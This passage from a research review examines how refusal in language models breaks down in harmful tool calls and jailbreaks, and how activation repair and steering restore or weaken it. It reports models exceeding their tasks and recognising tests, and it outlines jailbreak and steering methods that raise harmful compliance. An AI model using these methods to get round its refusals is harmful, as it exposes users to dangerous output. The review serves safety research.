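*Behavior Beyond Text*, by Gupta and colleagues, reports the most detailed repair test on a natural failure, harmful tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law, grouped into triples. Each triple presents the same request as a chat prompt without tools, an ordinary prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the triples are harmful. Simple programs check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

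The five models refused 44 to 76 percent of the harmful requests in chat. When they had tools and an ordinary prompt, they made unsafe calls on 10 to 52 percent of the requests they had refused. The jailbreak-style pressure raised this figure from 52 to 66 percent in Qwen3 14B and from 29 to 35 percent in Mistral 7B, but not in the other three.

Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured the projection onto it just before each model's response. With tools, the average projection fell in four of the five models but not in Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

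The AUC, or area under the curve, measures separation, as it did in the earlier comparison of chat and tool prompts. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower projection than a randomly chosen run without one. For example, if three unsafe runs have projections of 1, 2 and 4, and two safe runs have projections of 3 and 5, the unsafe run is lower in five of the six possible pairs of an unsafe and a safe run, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

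A signal can predict an outcome without being a mediator, which is a step through which a cause produces the outcome. If the refusal signal mediates the effect of tools, giving the model tools lowers the signal, and the lower signal leads to the unsafe call. But tools might instead make the model treat a request as a routine job, which could separately lower the signal and lead to the call. The signal would then predict unsafe calls just as well, but restoring it would not stop them.

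To tell these apart, Gupta and colleagues replaced the projection in each tool run with its value from the matching chat prompt, then counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

| Model | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | AUC | Unsafe calls reversed by the repair | Reversals expected if chat refusals returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 0.81 | 24% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 0.76 | 20% | 35% |
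| Command R7B | 10% | 0.77 | 34% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 0.79 | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 0.86 | 13% | 60% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction is a strong predictor but only a partial mediator. The last column, calculated from their refusal and unsafe-call rates, estimates the share of unsafe calls that would be reversed if the repair restored chat behaviour exactly. Many unsafe calls would remain even then, because the models had not refused all of these requests in chat. Only about 35 percent of Mistral's unsafe calls were on requests it had refused in chat, so reversing 20 percent is more than half of the expected effect. The repair also achieved more than half of the expected effect in Command R, but it did much less in Qwen and Llama. Llama's expected figure is especially rough because its unsafe-call rate before the repair was 61 percent in this experiment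 and 29 percent in the main one.

In Gemma, the repair reversed far more tool calls than the recovery of chat refusals would explain. In nearly all of those reversals, the model made no tool call at all, so the repair may have disrupted tool use in general.

Most reversals in the other models also happened because the model stopped calling a tool. In Qwen, about 150 of 300 prompts led to unsafe calls. The repair reversed about 36 of these, roughly 22 because the model no longer called a tool. Of the calls the five models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the direction influences whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. However, making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and a refusal would look the same in this experiment. The experiment did not test whether the repair also stops calls on harmless requests,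 so it can't show whether these reversals are refusals or damage to the model. It also had no random-direction control.

The steering results show why the missing controls matter. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of calls on harmless requests. More encouragingly, milder steering in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful prompts without reducing harmless tool use. But in the four models whose signal fell, even the weakest steering was about two to four times as large as the average fall, so it did more than restore what tools had removed.

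### When a failed repair says little

The main weakness of *Behavior Beyond Text* is that several of its refusal directions may not represent refusal properly. Ablating a refusal direction should make a model refuse fewer harmful chat requests. In Command R, refusal fell from 68 to 33 percent, and it also fell in Mistral and Llama. But in Qwen it rose from 78 to 94 percent. In Gemma, ablating the original direction mostly produced unusable text, and an adjusted version raised refusal from 66 to 100 percent.

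A standard validity check from Arditi and colleagues' work tests whether ablating a direction changes how the model responds to harmless requests. It compares the model's next-token predictions before and after ablation, using the same kind of divergence measure as in the study of goal drift. A direction passes if the divergence is below 0.1. Only Command R's direction passed, scoring 0.04. Mistral's scored 0.25, Llama's 0.28, Qwen's 1.59 and Gemma's 11.34.

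The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Gupta and colleagues picked the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most. In every model, that layer was 81 to 84 percent of the way through, and Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search. Some other layers passed the check in Qwen and Llama, so a better repair may have been available for those models. No layer that Gupta and colleagues considered passed in Mistral or Gemma.

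If a low refusal signal causes unsafe tool calls, ablating the refusal direction should cause more of them. The rate clearly rose only in Command R, from 12 to 18 percent. It fell from 46 to 23.5 percent in Qwen and from 45 to 36 percent in Llama. Restoring the signal and removing it both reduced unsafe calls in Qwen, which is hard to explain if the direction simply controls refusal.

Command R therefore provides the best evidence for partial mediation, but it made only about 36 unsafe calls in the repair experiment, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of calls reversed is wide, from 20 to 49 percent. Its chat direction also had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with the direction computed from tool prompts. In Llama the similarity was 0.21, so restoring the chat direction may have missed much of the signal that matters when tools are present. On requests Llama had refused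 in chat, a system message with explicit safety rules cut the rate of unsafe calls from 37 to 11 percent, so the model evidently has some way to withhold these calls that the repair did not activate.

Restoring even a valid refusal direction may change too little to bring back refusal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, gave models two-option questions and told them either to answer or to withhold the answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, copying the activation at the last token from an answering run into a refusing run was enough to make the model give the answer. Copying the last token's activation from a refusing run into an answering run did not restore refusal, but copying the activations at the last three tokens raised explicit refusal from 0 to 84 percent.

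Adding an average direction also restored refusal unreliably. At a strength of 0.5, it stopped Qwen 2.5 7B from answering, but explicit refusal reached 84 percent only at a strength of 2. In the 14B and 32B versions, adding the direction had little effect on behaviour. These refusals followed an instruction to withhold a harmless answer, so they may differ from safety refusals. However, Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on a selected set of harmful prompts.

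*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that even five dimensions do not reliably control refusal in more general contexts. Restoring one direction may therefore be a fair test for a harmful question in chat, but too narrow for an agent that should decline an unauthorised action.

### Unintended effects of steering

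Steering can also cause the failures it is meant to repair. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of several open models. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 percent to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model. Steering with sparse autoencoder features for harmless concepts had about as large an effect. One of the most harmful features in Llama 3.1 8B represented "brand identity", and steering with it led the model to write a scam email after stating that it would not.

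The harmful features had almost no cosine similarity to a known refusal direction, so Korznikov and colleagues reject the idea that the features work simply by pointing away from refusal. The features could still lower the refusal signal indirectly by changing the output of later layers, which cosine similarity at the steering layer would not detect. Steering in the middle layers did more damage than steering in late ones, which fits an indirect effect.

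These vectors rarely worked on every request. But when 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with a single request about bombs were averaged, the resulting vector worked on many more requests. In Falcon3 7B, the averaged vector raised compliance with other harmful requests from 5.7 to 63.4 percent. A control that uses only one or two random directions could therefore easily give a misleading baseline.

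Steering vectors chosen for a useful purpose can also weaken refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful answers from 4 to 42 percent. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that jailbreaks were more successful when a model was steered with vectors learned from harmless data, such as one that makes it write in a fixed data format. These vectors moved the model's representations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones, which reduced the margin for refusal. This is some evidence that a harmless change can reduce the same margin that a jailbreak does, although ordinary users do not steer activations.

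### Steering only when it is needed

Selective methods are designed to restore refusal without affecting everything else. Activation capping, for example, changes an activation only when its projection is too low, and Memory Steering uses a classifier to set the steering strength. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes other methods that either adjust the strength using harmfulness and refusal directions or monitor internal states and steer only when necessary.

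AlphaSteer learns a matrix Δ that computes a different steering vector for each activation h:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta h \approx 0 \ \text{(harmless)}, \qquad \Delta h \approx r \ \text{(harmful)}$$

Here r is the refusal vector and λ is the steering strength. To keep Δh near zero for harmless prompts, the matrix uses only directions in which harmless activations are close to zero, called their null space. Suppose two harmless activations are (2, 0) and (5, 0), a harmful one is (2, 3), and the refusal vector is (0, 6). A matrix that sets the first number to zero and doubles the second gives (0, 0) for both harmless activations and the refusal vector, (0, 6), for the harmful one. In real models, harmless activations are at least slightly nonzero in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions where these activations are smallest as the null space.

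| Model | Jailbreaks blocked without steering | With the plain refusal vector | With AlphaSteer | XSTest questions answered without steering | With the plain refusal vector | With AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 97% | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 82% | 6% | 79% |

These are strong results for a defence. They also show that most of the jailbroken prompts still differed internally from harmless ones, since the matrix could not otherwise have treated them differently. The exception was the cipher attack on Llama, where AlphaSteer blocked only 63 percent of prompts.

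AlphaSteer is a poor test of whether two failures share a cause, because it learns to produce a refusal vector whenever an activation looks like one from a harmful request, whether or not the failure had removed that vector. It could therefore repair two failures with different causes without affecting harmless requests. A repair test still needs to check that harmless requests are unaffected, but passing that check does not show that the repair is specific to one cause.

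### A test that could separate the explanations

In the repair experiment in *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B harmful propositions in three forms: a statement, a question, and the question followed by "Yes." The model refused 29.6 percent of the statements, 8.3 percent of the questions and 19.4 percent of the questions with "Yes", although the last form endorses the same claim as the statement. In 13 cases, it refused the statement but neither of the other forms.

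At layer 52, chosen using other prompts, the researchers replaced the activations on the last 21 tokens of the affirmed question with those from the statement. Refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases, as expected, because the later layers then received almost the same input as in the refused run. A stricter test used one fixed correction for every prompt. It restored refusal in some new cases as well, but also made the model refuse some harmless prompts.

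This is good evidence that an internal difference left after the "Yes" causes these failures, but copying whole activations does not show how much of the effect comes from the refusal signal. To compare a jailbreak with a natural failure, researchers would need to restore that signal on its own and then try a second repair closer to the cause. They could begin with requests that a model refuses in plain English, answers with a gibberish suffix, and also answers in a natural condition, such as a long document. The test would then have four steps:

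1. Using separate requests, find a refusal direction and check that it controls refusal in both conditions and barely affects harmless requests.
2. Restore the refusal signal just before the reply, at its value in the matching refused run. This is the late repair.
3. Restore what the suffix changed earlier, such as the outputs of the attention heads that it draws away from the harmful words. This is the early repair, and researchers should develop it on the jailbreak alone.
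4. Apply both repairs to both failures, and compare them with many random changes of the same size and with harmless requests in the same conditions.

| Late repair | Early repair | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes both failures | Fixes both failures | They share a cause |
| Fixes both failures | Fixes only the jailbreak | Different causes lower the same signal |
| Fixes only the jailbreak | Fixes only the jailbreak | The natural failure does not depend mainly on the lost refusal signal |
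| Fixes neither failure | Fixes neither failure | The repairs may be too narrow, so no conclusion |

The third result would be convincing only if a wider repair, such as copying all the activations at several tokens from the natural failure's own refused run, fixed that failure. Otherwise, the experiment might be unable to restore refusal in that condition at all. Researchers should also test the early repair in the other direction, developing it on the natural failure and applying it to the jailbreak.

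Ball and colleagues have already applied repairs from one type of jailbreak to another, but nobody seems to have done this between jailbreaks and natural failures with all these controls. Such a test would need more than 13 cases unless the effect were as large as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. If a repair reversed 34 percent of failures, as in Command R, and random changes reversed 14 percent, as in Kwon's test, researchers would need about 70 failures of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

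## Collecting natural failures to compare with jailbreaks

A repair test on the scale described above needs about 70 natural failures of each kind, all from models whose activations researchers can read. Researchers produced most of the natural failures in the experiments so far by padding a prompt, compressing it, rewriting it as a multiple-choice question or having another model play the user. Failures in ordinary use are hard to collect because they are rare and mostly happen in private conversations. The most widely used models are also closed, so outsiders can see their replies but not their activations.

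There are few detailed public records of serious cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. Its compilers note that many public accounts give very little detail, and that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

Constructed tests are easier to run, but models can often recognise them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failures there may have different causes from its failures in real use.

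### Logs of real use

The most useful public logs for studying activations are from 2023. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains a million conversations between visitors to a free website and 25 models. Almost half were with Vicuna 13B, an open model, so anyone with its weights and the exact text of a conversation can recompute the activations.

Zheng and colleagues list Vicuna as a model without safety-related training, so its harmful replies are weak evidence of how trained refusal breaks down. Llama 2 13B Chat is a better subject, but the logs contain only 29,971 conversations with it. A content filter flagged the user's messages in 831 of these and the model's replies in 53.

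Even those 53 may not be natural failures. Zheng and colleagues call any conversation with a flagged user message a jailbreak attempt, whether or not the user tried a jailbreak technique. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) has the same problem. It sorts 2.2 million conversations by toxicity score and counts a successful jailbreak whenever both sides score above 0.5, so it would count a plain harmful request that the model answers as a jailbreak. *ToxicChat* (2023) labels jailbreak attempts separately, but covers only the first exchange of each conversation.

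For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The first release had about a million conversations, and *WildChat 4.8M Full* extends the collection to 4.7 million, through July 2025. All the conversations are with closed models.

A toxicity filter is not enough to find safety failures in WildChat. Two classifiers together flagged 10.5 percent of user messages in the first release but agreed on only 3.7 percent, and 88.5 percent of the messages flagged by one of the classifiers were sexual. Users also pasted in jailbreaks from the internet, including seven well-known ones that appear 9,845 times in total. Exact copies are easy to remove, but improvised attacks are harder to recognise.

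Newer logs often depend on what people choose to share. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public. These conversations can supply examples of failures, but they can't show how common failures are. Donated conversations have the same limitation, and many may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from companion chatbots and kept 145 after removing short ones and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity.

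The largest collection for agents is Richards, Horikawa and colleagues' *AgentLogs* (2026), which covers 635,886 coding sessions on GitHub. The logs contain prompts, reasoning and tool calls with their results, and they include failed sessions. The researchers collected them without asking developers to opt in, which avoids the bias towards early adopters in *SWE-chat* (2026). But nearly all the sessions with a known model used Claude or GPT models.

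*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. A model flagged 29,896 possible episodes, and a second check kept 53.9 percent. Two experts reviewed a sample of those kept and judged 93 percent to be genuine. Most episodes were ordinary friction rather than safety failures, but in 10.2 percent the agent went beyond its assigned task. The method misses failures that the developer did not notice or fixed without comment.

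### Simulated users and rewritten requests

Simulated users let researchers test any open model in as many conversations as their computing resources allow. Researchers also know what the user wants, because they wrote the instructions. But simulated users don't behave quite like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people and more similar to one another. They also gave more information at the start and tended not to push back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

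The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, compared with 92.7 for people measured against each other. The study did not include distressed users, but simulators that rarely show realistic frustration are a poor way to find failures that frustration causes.

Simulations of agents have a similar limit, because they show that a model can fail in a given way but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Anthropic describes simulated agents that secretly changed code or coached people to reveal confidential information, and says that these are not real-world incidents.

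Each rewritten benchmark request, such as a multiple-choice version, has a matched run on the original request. But researchers have to choose the rewrites in advance, so they only find failures caused by changes they thought to try. Logs work better for discovering which conditions cause failures, which researchers can then test more reliably with rewrites.

### Finding one failure in 10,000

If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, two million conversations would contain 200 failures. This rate is plausible for some problems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that about one Claude conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and more specific failures are probably rarer.

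A judge model that catches 90 percent of failures would find 180. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 1,999,800 conversations, it would add about 2,000 false alarms, so only 8 percent of the 2,180 flagged conversations would be real failures. The table shows how these numbers change with the judge and the conversations searched.

| Search of 2 million conversations | Real failures found | False alarms | Share of flagged cases that are real |
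|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 180 | 2,000 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 180 | 200 | 47% |
| Catches 20%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| First judge, but failures are twice as common | 360 | 2,000 | 15% |

The last row shows the benefit of a rough first filter. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its guidelines for model behaviour. People would still have to check the flagged conversations, but at five minutes each, 2,180 conversations would take about 180 hours, which is feasible for a research group.

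Missed failures are a more serious problem, because nobody reviews them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge used on real transaction agents detected only about 20 percent of known failure patterns. The failures a judge finds are probably the more blatant ones. If these also have higher projections on the harmfulness direction, the sample will make natural failures look more like blocked refusal than they are.

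Researchers can correct an estimated failure rate for the judge's errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here θ is the true failure rate, p is the share of conversations flagged, q₁ is the share of failures that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of other conversations that it does not flag. With the numbers above, p is 0.00109 and the formula recovers the true failure rate of one in 10,000.

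For rare failures, the estimate is very sensitive to q₀, the share of safe conversations that the judge flags. If researchers assume this share is 0.1 percent, their estimate more than doubles when the true share is 0.11 percent and falls below zero when it is 0.09 percent. The formula also cannot identify which flagged conversations are real failures, and researchers need that information to study activations.

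### Confounds and matched controls

Comparing the confirmed failures with randomly chosen safe conversations would reveal many internal differences unrelated to the failure. The failed conversations might be longer, cover different topics or use different wording.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, with more than 98 percent accuracy. They then rewrote the harmful requests to be harmless but kept their structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled 63 to 92 percent of these requests harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. The classifiers had evidently learned how harmful requests in the training data were phrased.

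Topic has a similar effect. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, computed directions from ordinary harmful and harmless requests in five models, then tested them on 70 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and with similar framing. A pair might contrast spreading malware with analysing it for an authorised investigation. The AUC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary requests to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, the directions flagged at least 94 percent of the harmful requests, but also 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones.

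Within a pair, however, the harmful request had the higher projection 83 to 93 percent of the time, so each failure needs its own control. If a failure and its control share a topic, length and wording, subtracting one activation from the other largely cancels the effects of these features. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* uses topic-matched pairs for this reason. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same direction as subtracting the two overall averages, so the benefit comes from matching the requests.

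A control with harmless requests also shows which internal changes are normal. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal drops at the first generated token. This drop also occurs for harmless requests in one of their models, but much less in another. Without the control, the drop could be mistaken for part of a failure.

Two people can type the same question about malware, one to defend a network and the other to attack it. The model receives the same text from both, so no control can separate the two cases. The user's intent affects only whether the reply should count as a failure. Researchers should therefore label what the text asks for and any authorisation it states, and leave out cases where judging the reply depends on facts the model could not know.

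### Replaying a closed model's failure in an open one

Researchers can run the transcript of a closed model's failure through an open model and record the open model's activations. These activations show how the open model represents the text, but they don't explain why the closed model failed. For a valid replay, researchers must cut the transcript before the failure and let the open model continue. If it also fails, they have a natural failure of the open model, with a real user's words as the context.

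The closed model's transcript has to be cut before the first harmful step. If that step is included, it could have a similar effect to a prefill attack, and the resulting failure would no longer be natural. In *History Anchors* (2026), models that had never chosen the unsafe action chose it more than 90 percent of the time after researchers added a made-up history of unsafe actions and a one-sentence request for consistency.

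Replaying conversations from one model with another can predict how often the second will fail, at least when the models are related. Williams and colleagues took conversations from earlier versions of ChatGPT and had a newer model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of model and problem, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the replay software differed from the real service, rather than because the conversations came from an older model.

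Public conversations are a weaker substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. Most predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones, but errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related problems. An agent's behaviour depends on files and services outside the transcript, and once the new model makes a different tool call, the recorded tool results no longer apply.

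These studies compared rates, so they do not show that a particular failure will recur in another model. Many will not, and researchers should expect to lose cases at this step. Researchers can instead search for new failures in open models' replies to real prompts. *WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) provides replies to WildChat prompts from more than 50 open models. The files nyu-dice-lab lists include about 990,000 conversations each for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, two of the models in which Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a failure, each model's set would contain about 99 failures, and a judge with 90 percent recall would find about 89 of them.

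### What a usable dataset would contain

Each entry should start from a failure that recurs when researchers rerun the model, and contain:

- **The original context:** everything the model received, including the system message, tool schemas and tool results, with the exact model version and sampling settings.
- **A safe twin:** the same request with as little changed as possible, so that the model behaves safely. For a failure in a long document, this could be the same document with the harmful passage moved.
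- **A jailbroken twin:** the safe twin with an attack added, so that the model does the same harmful thing as in the original.
- **A harmless twin:** the original with the harmful part replaced by something harmless of similar length and wording, to check that a repair does not make the model refuse everything.
- **The turning point:** the token at which harmful behaviour became likely.

When a model takes a harmful action that nobody requested, there is no refused request to jailbreak. Researchers could ask for the action outright, check that the model refuses, and then add a jailbreak. This changes the request as well as adding a jailbreak, so the comparison would be less controlled.

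To find the turning point, researchers can cut the output at successive tokens, sample continuations from each cut and record what share are harmful, as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes for a joke that turned toxic. If the harmful share is 5 percent after one sentence, 10 percent after the next and 85 percent after the third, the turning point is in the third sentence, and cuts within that sentence can locate the token. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute, in which a separate safety model labels each token of the reasoning. But a safety model may flag the text only once it looks harmful, which could be well after the outcome became likely.

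Parts of such a dataset exist. Gupta and colleagues' triples for tool calls include ordinary and jailbreak-style versions of each request, but the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, come closest to locating the turn in whole conversations. Their dataset has 4,167 conversations, many of them in pairs that share a scenario, with a harmful aim in one and a harmless aim in the other. They replaced individual user messages with neutral ones, reran the conversation and measured how much less harmful the result was.

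This produced strong evidence about which text was responsible in 632 of the 1,217 harmful conversations in the main set. Two reviewers of the test conversations both confirmed a harmful outcome in 84.2 percent of the cases with strong evidence, but in only 41.9 percent of those that relied on a model's judgement alone. However, all the harmful conversations are deliberate attacks. No public dataset seems to combine real natural failures with matching safe and jailbroken versions in open models.

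To test whether their measurements predict failures, researchers should set aside some models and topics from the start. They must keep all the twins of one failure on the same side of the split, or the test would include near-copies of the training cases. A direction from one model has no meaning in another model's activations, so researchers would reuse the procedure, not the direction. In each new model, they would compute the measurements from the jailbroken twins alone, then predict which of the original contexts lead to failure.

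Researchers could also test whether models that are easier to jailbreak fail more often in ordinary use. With seven models, as in the comparison of attacks in chat and with tools, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 50 independent models, about 0.28 would be enough. The models in WildChat-50M are not fully independent, since several are versions of the same Llama or Mistral model, so the actual threshold would be somewhere between these values.
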